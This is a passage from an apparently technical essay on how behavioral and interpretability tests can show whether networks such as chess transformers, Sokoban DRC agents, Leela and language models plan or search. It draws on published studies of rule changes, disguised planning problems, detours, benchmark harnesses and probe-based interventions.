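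A tester can't relocate "right" in CoinRun, because it is a direction, but could build a level where the only way further right begins with several steps to the left. An agent with a simple habit of moving right would get stuck, while one that searched for positions further to the right would find the detour if it looked far enough ahead. A more complex habit, such as turning back at a wall, might also succeed, so the tester would need detours of several shapes. Changing the objective of a familiar game, as some chess variants do, has a similar advantage because it changes which moves are good while leaving the board recognizable.

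### Revaluation in language models

With a language model, the tester can describe the six states in a prompt and then say that the rewards or links have changed. But all the information remains in the prompt, so the model can read the current links and trace each path as if it had never seen the old ones. The test then measures how well the model reads and follows links, which the star graphs already test.

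A closer equivalent would fine-tune the model first on the two complete paths and then on the changed second halves, and then ask it which start is better. If the model had to answer without writing any reasoning, it would have to combine the new information with the old in a single forward pass to succeed. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model might be able to compare plans given in its prompt but not to connect facts it learned separately.

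*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a reward-reversal test in which no text tells the language model about rewards. The model would move between tiles labeled as path, gold or mold. After each move, the experimenter would add a pattern to the model's internal activity that corresponds to a reward or a punishment: strongly positive for gold, strongly negative for mold and slightly negative for path. If the model registers these signals as reward, it should learn within the conversation to seek gold and avoid mold. If the experimenter then reversed the signals, it should learn to do the opposite. The proposal draws on work by Ren and others, who optimized inputs that models strongly prefer and found that, over several turns, models came to choose the door that led to those inputs.

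The proposal is meant to test whether language models have an internal signal that works like reward, not whether they search. As a test of search, its weakness is that the model would experience the reversed signal right after stepping on each tile, so a learner that stored one value for gold and another for mold could update both and pass. To make the test stricter, the experimenter could present the reversed signals only in rounds that begin partway along a path, and then let the model choose from the start.

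## Changing the rules

Moving a goal changes which outcomes are worth reaching but leaves the effects of actions the same. A tester can also change the rules, so that familiar actions have new effects or old strategies stop working. A network that searches can plan with the new rules as soon as it has an accurate model of them, whereas a heuristic policy relies on responses it learned under the old rules. However, a tester usually can't tell whether the network has such a model, and many published tests make smaller changes that leave the rules themselves intact.

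### Three demands in one test

In the maze with a single fork, the way out leads down. The tester swaps two controls, so that pressing "up" moves the agent down and pressing "down" moves it up. The agent presses "down" at the fork, lands in the dead end and stays there. An observer cannot tell from this failure which of three things went wrong. The agent may not have noticed the change, it may have noticed that something is wrong without working out what the controls now do, or it may know what they do but be unable to work out where each branch leads.

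The tester can check a language model on each demand separately by asking what has changed, asking for the result of a single move, and asking for a plan after accurately describing the new rules. These checks matter because an agent has to meet all three demands. If it notices 95% of changes, then learns the new effects 95% of the time, but plans correctly only 20% of the time, it will succeed in 18% of attempts. Perfecting the first two abilities would raise this only to 20%.

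Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar pattern in language models of up to 27 billion parameters, which they gave 1,040 questions about planning problems. The statistical model they chose has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gives the probability of a correct answer as

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each ability and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). One ability covers immediate effects, such as whether a move is legal and what it changes. The other covers what a solver could eventually reach and which facts must become true along the way. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A version that added the abilities together fitted little better than a single overall ability.

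Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second. There may be more than two abilities, since statistical models with three or four predicted unseen answers slightly better. The rules never changed during the test, but the result suggests that a language model could learn exactly what each move does under new rules and still fail.

### A chess network on unfamiliar boards

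The chess program Stockfish chooses its moves by search. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters trained to copy Stockfish's choices in about 525 million positions, a case of distillation of search. Stockfish had spent about 1.5 seconds on a typical position, while the network answers in one forward pass without running a search program. Nothing in the setup forces the network's moves to be legal.

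The researchers filtered the training data to remove every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, and every position where one side has two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on positions of these kinds, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards with the two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights.

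| Boards | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
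| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network has evidently learned how the pieces move, not just which moves are common in familiar positions. But checking whether a move is legal takes very little lookahead. The hardest case is a pinned piece, which can't make a move that would expose its own king. In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, though 342 boards contained one.

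Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret. A puzzle has one clearly best move, while an ordinary position may have several good ones, so some of the gap between the puzzles and the other boards comes from how the researchers scored them. They also counted how often the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best. For Chess960 starting positions, the figure was 88.8%, but choosing at random among the usual first moves would score nearly as high. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and neither Stockfish nor the network usually moves a pawn just one square, which leaves 12. If Stockfish's ten best moves are all among those 12, a random choice from the 12 would match one of them 83% of the time.

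The result for knights and rooks is close to chance. A board with ten or so knights can easily have 70 legal moves. Random play would then match Stockfish's first choice 1.4% of the time and pick one of its top ten moves 14% of the time. The network scored 2.0% and 13.8%. White has such an advantage on these boards that many moves may win, so disagreeing with Stockfish is not necessarily a mistake. Counting how many moves the network needs to force checkmate would be a better measure.

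### New starting positions and a new way to win

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, but the aim is still checkmate. Horde changes much more. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them, while White still wins by checkmate.

Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20, with 100 games per pairing.

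| Game | Network's rank among six | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | third | 61% |
| Chess960 | fifth | 36% |
| Horde | last | 15% |

Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position, so the network's fall from third to fifth suggests part of its strength depends on familiar arrangements. Its first moves also suggest this. In 959 Chess960 starting positions, the network advanced the pawn in the c or d column two squares 695 times, as players often do in standard chess. Stockfish did so 267 times and spread its choices over more pawns. These opening habits can't explain the tournament result by themselves, because a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides.

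The Horde result is much weaker evidence about search. The network's input lists the pieces, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights, with no label for the variant. It shows that White has no king, but not that Black now wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because its goal is checkmate, so the researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports variants. A program that certainly searches would also fail this test if it weren't given the new rules, just as it would fail a reward revaluation test if it couldn't detect the new reward.

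Mészáros and colleagues nevertheless see some adaptation in the network's play as Black, where it captures pieces and won more games than as White. Their table of results implies 45 wins in 250 games as Black, against 31 in 250 as White. They report 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colors and matches the overall score of 15%. Every engine in the tournament won more often as Black, and the weakest one improved far more than the network, from 40 wins as White to 93 as Black. Capturing pieces is also good in ordinary chess, so the network could have won these games by playing as it would in ordinary chess.

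### Why the opponents matter

The researchers also let the network play on the website Lichess, where it earned a rating of 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess with very short time limits. Its rating was no lower in Chess960, but a rating measures strength relative to opponents. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also get worse in Chess960, because they rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns. If the network and its opponents got worse by the same amount, its rating would stay the same.

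The two ratings are also less comparable than they look. The network's opponents had an average rating of 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess, and they were human in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard ones. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1571 should score about 6% of the points against opponents rated 2041. The network scored 30%, so either its opponents varied widely in strength or 100 games were too few for the rating to settle. A tester who wants to know how much a new rule weakens a network should keep the opponents the same and choose ones whose play the rule doesn't affect.

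### Stating the new rule in words

A language model can read a description of a rule change, which removes the main obstacle in Horde. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks and added a comprehension check, an easier question that a model can answer only if it has registered the new rule. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. The check for this task asked for the number that follows a given one.

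In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal after the knights and bishops had traded places. In the card game SET, three cards form a set if each attribute, such as color, is the same on all three or different on all three. The altered rule required two cards to show the same number of symbols and the third a different number. The table gives the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning.

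| Task | Ordinary rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |
| Legality of chess openings | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set of cards | 100% | 61% | 96% |

The chess result most clearly separates noticing a rule change from applying it. GPT-4 always correctly identified where the knights and bishops stood, yet its judgments were barely better than chance. But neither this task nor addition requires comparing plans, so the failures show only that GPT-4 had trouble working with the altered rules.

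SET involves searching among combinations. When Wu and colleagues gave the model two cards of a set, it had to find the third among ten cards. With one card given, there were 55 possible pairs, and with none, 220 possible sets. Accuracy fell from 100% to 24% and then to 15% under the ordinary rule, and from 61% to 6% and then to 3% under the altered rule. A tester who tried only the hardest version under the altered rule might attribute the 3% accuracy mostly to the new rule, even though accuracy was only 15% under the ordinary one.

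The altered game is also inherently harder. Two cards determine the third under the ordinary rule, but under the altered rule either of two cards would complete the set, so the solver has to check which one is on the table. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always make the two versions equally difficult. They also found that familiarity helped, as GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the researchers had presented the task, not from a fixed limit.

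### Planning problems in disguise

Another test keeps the rules and changes only the words. Drew McDermott, a researcher in automated planning, created a "Mystery" domain of this kind, and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to Blocks World. The new problems replace the names of actions and properties with misleading words or random strings. The prompt still includes what each action requires and changes, so a solver that relies only on this information should do as well as on the original problems.

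Early models solved few planning problems when the names in them were changed. A later version of *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading names and 12 of 600 with random ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, did better, but its accuracy still fell sharply. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 disguised problems.

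These problems had at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new and much harder problems from eight domains, including Sokoban and versions of Blocks World with up to 477 blocks. A later revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could not run code, and any valid plan counted as a solution.

| Solver | Plain names | Random names |
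|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a search program | 234 | 234 |

The disguise now barely affects the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and recognizing the original domains doesn't seem to explain this. In its written reasoning, the model consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban and Blocks World, and it could then have used methods it knew from training. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in those four domains and by the same number in the other four.

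This does not rule out heuristics that work from the stated rules. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a fixed procedure like the one that solves the Apple puzzles. In Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 plain problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini used many more tokens on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The extra reasoning could have gone into trying more plans, or just into keeping track of meaningless names.

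In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs that solve every problem in a domain. The models sometimes did better when the descriptions were disguised with meaningless symbols. Disguise therefore doesn't always make language models do worse, and the size of any drop may depend on whether the model has to produce a plan or a program.

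### Forced detours

A milder test keeps the rules the same but takes the agent off its usual route. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Each network received a starting point and a destination and produced one turn at a time. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. The researchers then replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones that still left a way to the destination. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

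| Share of turns overruled | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A search program with a correct street map would plan again from wherever a detour left it. The network trained on shortest routes could not recover from detours, even though 97% of its routes without them were the shortest possible. The network trained on random walks had wandering routes throughout its training data, so detours were not new to it, and its success is weaker evidence of replanning than it may appear. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations, and they concluded that the networks had not learned the real street map.

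Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internals and reached a different conclusion. They found that the network had an accurate map but sometimes failed to track its position on it. Long detours make this more likely because they leave the network far from its destination after many turns, which rarely happens in training. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the current position, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. From the network's behavior alone, these tracking failures had looked like the result of a bad map. They may not be the only problem, since more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

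A tester without access to the network's internals could check this by starting a new ride from the intersection where a detour ended. If the network then reaches the destination, it has learned the streets but had lost track of its position. Even perfect recovery would be poor evidence of search, though. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network favors legal turns toward the destination, using what they call a goal compass. Choosing the turn that points most nearly toward the destination doesn't require comparing whole routes.

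### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, so the test covers all three demands and adds discovery of the goal. The rules are new rather than altered versions of familiar ones, so players have fewer old habits to fall back on.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, ran the model in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The table shows the scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

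| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model with different software around it, so comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing the history also tripled Sol's scores. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness.

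A failure in the standard harness can thus come from forgetting what earlier moves revealed, which is easy to mistake for an inability to learn the rules or to plan. The harness also changes the result of a test with extra computation. More reasoning effort helps a great deal in the standard harness, apart from the odd result at the lowest setting, but hardly at all in the provider's. Scores in the provider's harness are already so close to 100% that they can barely rise, so the flat results there don't mean that Astra has stopped using its reasoning to plan.

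Success on these games rules out a policy that only memorized responses to particular levels, assuming the private test games did not leak into training. Astra also seems unlikely to have tried every option in the game itself, because in the provider's harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. Any trial and error it needed to choose its moves must have happened mostly outside the game. But the low action count is equally consistent with searching through possible plans and with seeing the solution at once after discovering the rules.

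Astra's notes record rules, positions and sequences of future actions, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. These sequences are plans, but any alternatives the model considered would mostly be in its hidden reasoning.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, let the model run its own code, which gave direct evidence of search. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen. This search runs in ordinary code outside the network, but it shows that Astra can turn newly discovered rules into a correct search problem.

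The benchmark's score doesn't separate these abilities, but a tester could separate them using the same games. After a model has mastered several levels, the tester could change one rule without warning and ask the model to predict the next screen before every action. If the model kept predicting by the old rule after the screen had contradicted it, that would mean it hadn't noticed the change or hadn't adjusted to it. If it predicted correctly but moved poorly, that would suggest a problem with planning, and the tester could then check whether access to code fixes it.

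## What internal evidence says about networks that pass the tests

The DRC does well on most behavioral tests of planning, and two groups of researchers have studied its internals to see why. Both found plans that the network forms, revises and acts on. It took longer to work out whether the network compares alternative plans, and the answer so far covers only part of the agent's behavior. In chess networks, researchers have found look-ahead within a single forward pass, but also positions where a network looks ahead correctly and still plays the wrong move.

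### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a small formula that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. Each layer of the DRC stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To predict which way the agent will next push a box off a square, a probe scores five answers: up, down, left, right and never. Each score is a weighted sum of the 32 numbers, with separate weights for each answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the level by itself.

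A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they change the internal numbers and watch what the agent does. Replacing g with g + w raises the score for "up" by w · w, which is always positive. If the agent then pushes the box up when it would otherwise have pushed it left, the edited information influences its behavior.

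### From reading plans to changing them

Bush and colleagues thought behavioral tests had not settled whether the DRC plans, so they trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for internal evidence in three steps.

The first probes predicted two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes given the network's internal state did far better than probes given the board itself. Including activations from neighboring squares helped little, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. Across the whole board, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing step.

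To see how the plans develop, the researchers made the agent wait for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 levels and read out the plan after each of the 15 runs through the layers. The plan matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network drafted a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues say the algorithm strongly resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples in individual levels, but a network that draws a rough route and corrects it square by square could produce the same sequences of plans.

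Finally, they edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after random edits of similar size.

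| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often worked too, probably because a disturbance that turns the agent away from the short route leaves it only the long one. The clearest result therefore comes from editing the box's route in layer 3, where random edits almost never succeeded. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, its internal plan also switched to the long route.

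### How often interventions work on ordinary levels

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on a DRC(3,3) with eight times as much training, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe for box moves predicted over 90% of the moves correctly 50 steps in advance. They also used a more precise edit, the smallest change to the internal numbers h that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α. For a probe with weights p whose score is below α, the edited numbers are

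h′ = h + p(α − p · h)/(p · p),

and multiplying both sides by p confirms that the new score is α.

They tried this on several probes. F1, the predictive score in the table, balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. The last two columns show how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Predictive score | Average success of edits | Best case |
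|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing the activations it read almost never changed the agent's behavior. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that the agent uses the information. The network may contain it only as a by-product of something else it computes.

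The researchers noticed that the network seemed to resist edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end. The best-case figure is meant to allow for this. It counts a case as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a dead end. But three attempts succeed more often than one for any reason. If each attempt worked 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work in

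1 − (1 − 0.493)³ ≈ 87%

of cases. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other rows, close to the reported figures. The best-case results are therefore about what one would expect from the averages alone, and they don't show that avoiding dead ends explains the failed edits. Another explanation that the researchers offer is that they edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the board still held the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

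They found some evidence that the network considered more than one plan, since the predicted route of a box sometimes changed. But they found no sign of several plans existing at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed, so they tentatively concluded that the DRC does not search.

### Competing paths

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network instead of relying on probes. The network's three layers store 96 numbers per square, forming 96 grids the size of the board. According to the paper, 59 of these grids hold parts of planned paths. In a "box down" grid, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box down from there.

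The network builds a path in several stages:

- The picture of the board starts short path segments at the boxes and targets.
- Fixed weights extend each segment to the next square, more strongly straight ahead than around a corner.
- A wall produces a negative number, which spreads back along the segment and weakens it, so that another branch can grow.
- Where several directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the others until the strongest one remains.

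The researchers tested these stages with interventions. On a level with two equally good routes for one box, both routes appeared at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. On a larger level, a path growing back from the target hit a wall, faded and gave way to a branch that led to the box. When the researchers made the negative number at the wall positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit kept a neighboring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of the cases tested in grids for distant moves. The rate was only 48.9% in grids for the next few moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

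This gives good reason to revise the earlier conclusion, at least for the route of a single box. The network generates competing partial plans and chooses between them. The remaining question is whether it evaluates their outcomes. It detects when a route runs into a wall, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. When the researchers started the network with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one only when the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter had two.

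The network normally prefers short routes because they connect first. Breadth-first search is a search algorithm that also finds a shortest route by accepting the first one to reach the goal, without assigning each route a value. The probe for values failed, but it may have missed the network's comparison of plans because the researchers expected a separate number for each plan. In their later account, the strength of a path serves as both the plan and its value.

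### Where the two groups disagree

The two groups agree that the DRC contains plans, improves them with more computation and acts on them. Much of their remaining disagreement is about the word "search". Bush and colleagues use it to describe how routes grow and change, while Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, reserved it for choosing among competing plans. An agent that repeatedly repairs a single plan could therefore count as searching under the first definition but not the second.

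The two papers also seemed to disagree about how often editing the agent's own route works. It worked in up to 98.8% of cases for Bush and colleagues, but in 7.1% on average for the other group. The later paper suggests that the results differ because the grids for the agent's moves matter only when it is not pushing a box, and the other group's tests did not exclude moments when it was. In the levels Bush and colleagues built, the edited route was a walk to another part of the board, which is when these grids should matter most. Bush and colleagues also edited several squares and kept editing as the agent moved.

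The groups also differed over whether rival plans exist at the same time. The parallel growth that Bush and colleagues observed doesn't settle this, because routes for four different boxes are parts of one plan rather than alternatives. The two routes for a single box in the later paper are much better evidence, because the agent can use only one of them.

### Checking the behavioral results

Internal evidence explains some of the DRC's test results, such as its failure on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's representation of a path weakens as the path gets longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. Its procedure for extending a path was sound, but the network originally failed on the larger levels because the signal faded.

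Success with extra boxes in the test by Guez and colleagues looks less impressive from inside, because the network plans each box's path separately.

The mechanism found so far does not explain the most important behavioral result, which is that thinking time helps the agent mainly by stopping it from placing a box too early and blocking the others. Avoiding that mistake requires foresight about the order of the boxes. The mechanism explains how the network finds a route for one box, but the researchers say it does not account for how or when the network switches between boxes. They also saw that irrelevant changes, such as moving the agent by one square, could alter which plan it chose. The DRC may compare routes for a single box and still rely on heuristics to decide which box to push first.

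A network can also plan without being able to pass the extra thinking time test. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. Such a network has no memory between time steps, so it can't use extra time to plan further.

### Look-ahead in one pass through a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single forward pass through 15 layers. It was trained on data that an earlier version of Leela produced by tree search, so this is another case of distillation of search.

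In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to move the knight. The researchers tested this with activation patching, running Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copying the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. To target more than simple pattern recognition, they chose alterations that changed Leela's move but had little effect on a weaker network.

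Across 22,500 puzzles, the network's choice of first move depended unusually strongly on the square where the player's second move would land. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect from patching an unrelated square would turn 50% into about 37%. An attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. A probe could also predict where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

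Leela seems to work out some consequences of future moves. In another experiment, the researchers blocked information about what the moved piece could do from its future square, such as a rook attacking the king. The odds of the correct first move fell sharply in 60% of puzzles. This makes it less likely that Leela produced the earlier results by recognizing a familiar combination and recalling both moves together.

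Jenner and colleagues do not claim to have found search. They studied one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. They selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent replied on the square where the first move had landed, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so look-ahead may play a smaller part in ordinary positions.

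*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. It also presents evidence that Leela considers several possible sequences of moves. This is closer to search, but a network could represent several sequences without using their outcomes to choose between them.

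### Correct look-ahead and a wrong move

Leela's middle layers sometimes have the correct solution to a puzzle when its final output does not. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 such puzzles by feeding the numbers from each layer directly into the network's final stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still present in these puzzles. Probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

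Most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that Leela's last layers favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. They adjusted the numbers in the second-to-last layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the abandoned solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain may therefore come from bolder play in general, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from restoring solutions the network had already found.

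These puzzles confound behavioral tests by hiding look-ahead. Nearly half end in checkmate, and in about half of those, the player needs only two moves to win. Someone testing for depth would count Leela's failures on these short puzzles as evidence that it cannot look even a short way ahead.

They also count against a search in which Leela's network chooses moves by comparing its own estimates of each side's chance of winning. When the researchers ran the network on the positions after the correct move and after its chosen move, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of the puzzles. Comparing these estimates should therefore have led it to play the correct move. But the estimates came from separate passes with the move already on the board, and a single pass may not be able to compute them for every option.

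### What probes and interventions leave open

Even a successful intervention doesn't show how the network produced its plan, because it could follow an edited route just as readily if it had recalled the original from memory. To find out whether the network compares routes, researchers have to identify the alternatives and then change whatever decides between them, as they did when they cut the connections between rival routes in the DRC.

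Failing to find a comparison is weak evidence that there is none. Researchers usually look for parts they know from hand-written algorithms, such as a separate value for each plan, but a network may do the same computation in another form. Even in the DRC, 21 of the 96 grids have no clear label, and the researchers say that some of the activity in those grids matters, particularly on difficult levels.

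The findings also cover few kinds of network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path grids and competition between directions in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism was not particular to one training run. But all of these networks had the same design and played the same game, and a transformer that solves Sokoban might use a different mechanism.

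## Combining the tests and calibrating them on known algorithms

Behavioral tests use only a network's outputs, and every signature of search could have another cause. Several signatures together can make a stronger case for search, but they add less if a single other cause could produce them all. Testers can also run the same tests on programs whose algorithms they know, to measure how often each test gives the wrong answer.

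### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that converses without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. For each later reply, it repeats the search using the whole exchange so far. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

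A lookup table could pass any behavioral test of search. For any finite set of Sokoban levels, it could store the right move for every position, and the changes the tester expects after adding thinking steps or moving the goal. So no finite set of responses can prove that a system searches.

Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior matters, not the nature of its internal processes. That dispute has little bearing on search, which is an internal process by definition.

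Block also considers the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. An hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, each drawn from 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, would require storing 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A tester studying a real network can still use the objection. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a table can reproduce any conversation of limited length, but that its size grows exponentially with that length. Anyone who claims that a computer could never pass such a test, or that a table could not pass a test of search, therefore has to make a claim about resources.

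*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on an online forum, calculates the smallest possible table. Suppose the table has N entries, counting questions and answers separately, and the i-th distinct string appears n_i times. The most compact unambiguous code uses log₂(N/n_i) bits for that string, so the table needs at least

L = Σ n_i log₂(N/n_i)

bits. If the questions and answers are all different, k tests need 2k log₂(2k) bits. A table for 1,000 puzzles would fit into about 22,000 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes. A network with 270 million weights, at 16 bits each, has room for about 80 million such pairs. The bound is lower still for a table that uses a scrambled form of the question as an address, because it doesn't have to store the questions.

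Memory limits alone will therefore rarely rule out a table. Training data is a stricter limit, because a table built by training can hold only the answers that training supplied. If the tester knows that the test problems are new, success rules out pure recall, but the network could still be using rules that carry over from old problems to new ones.

### Distilling a search program into a network

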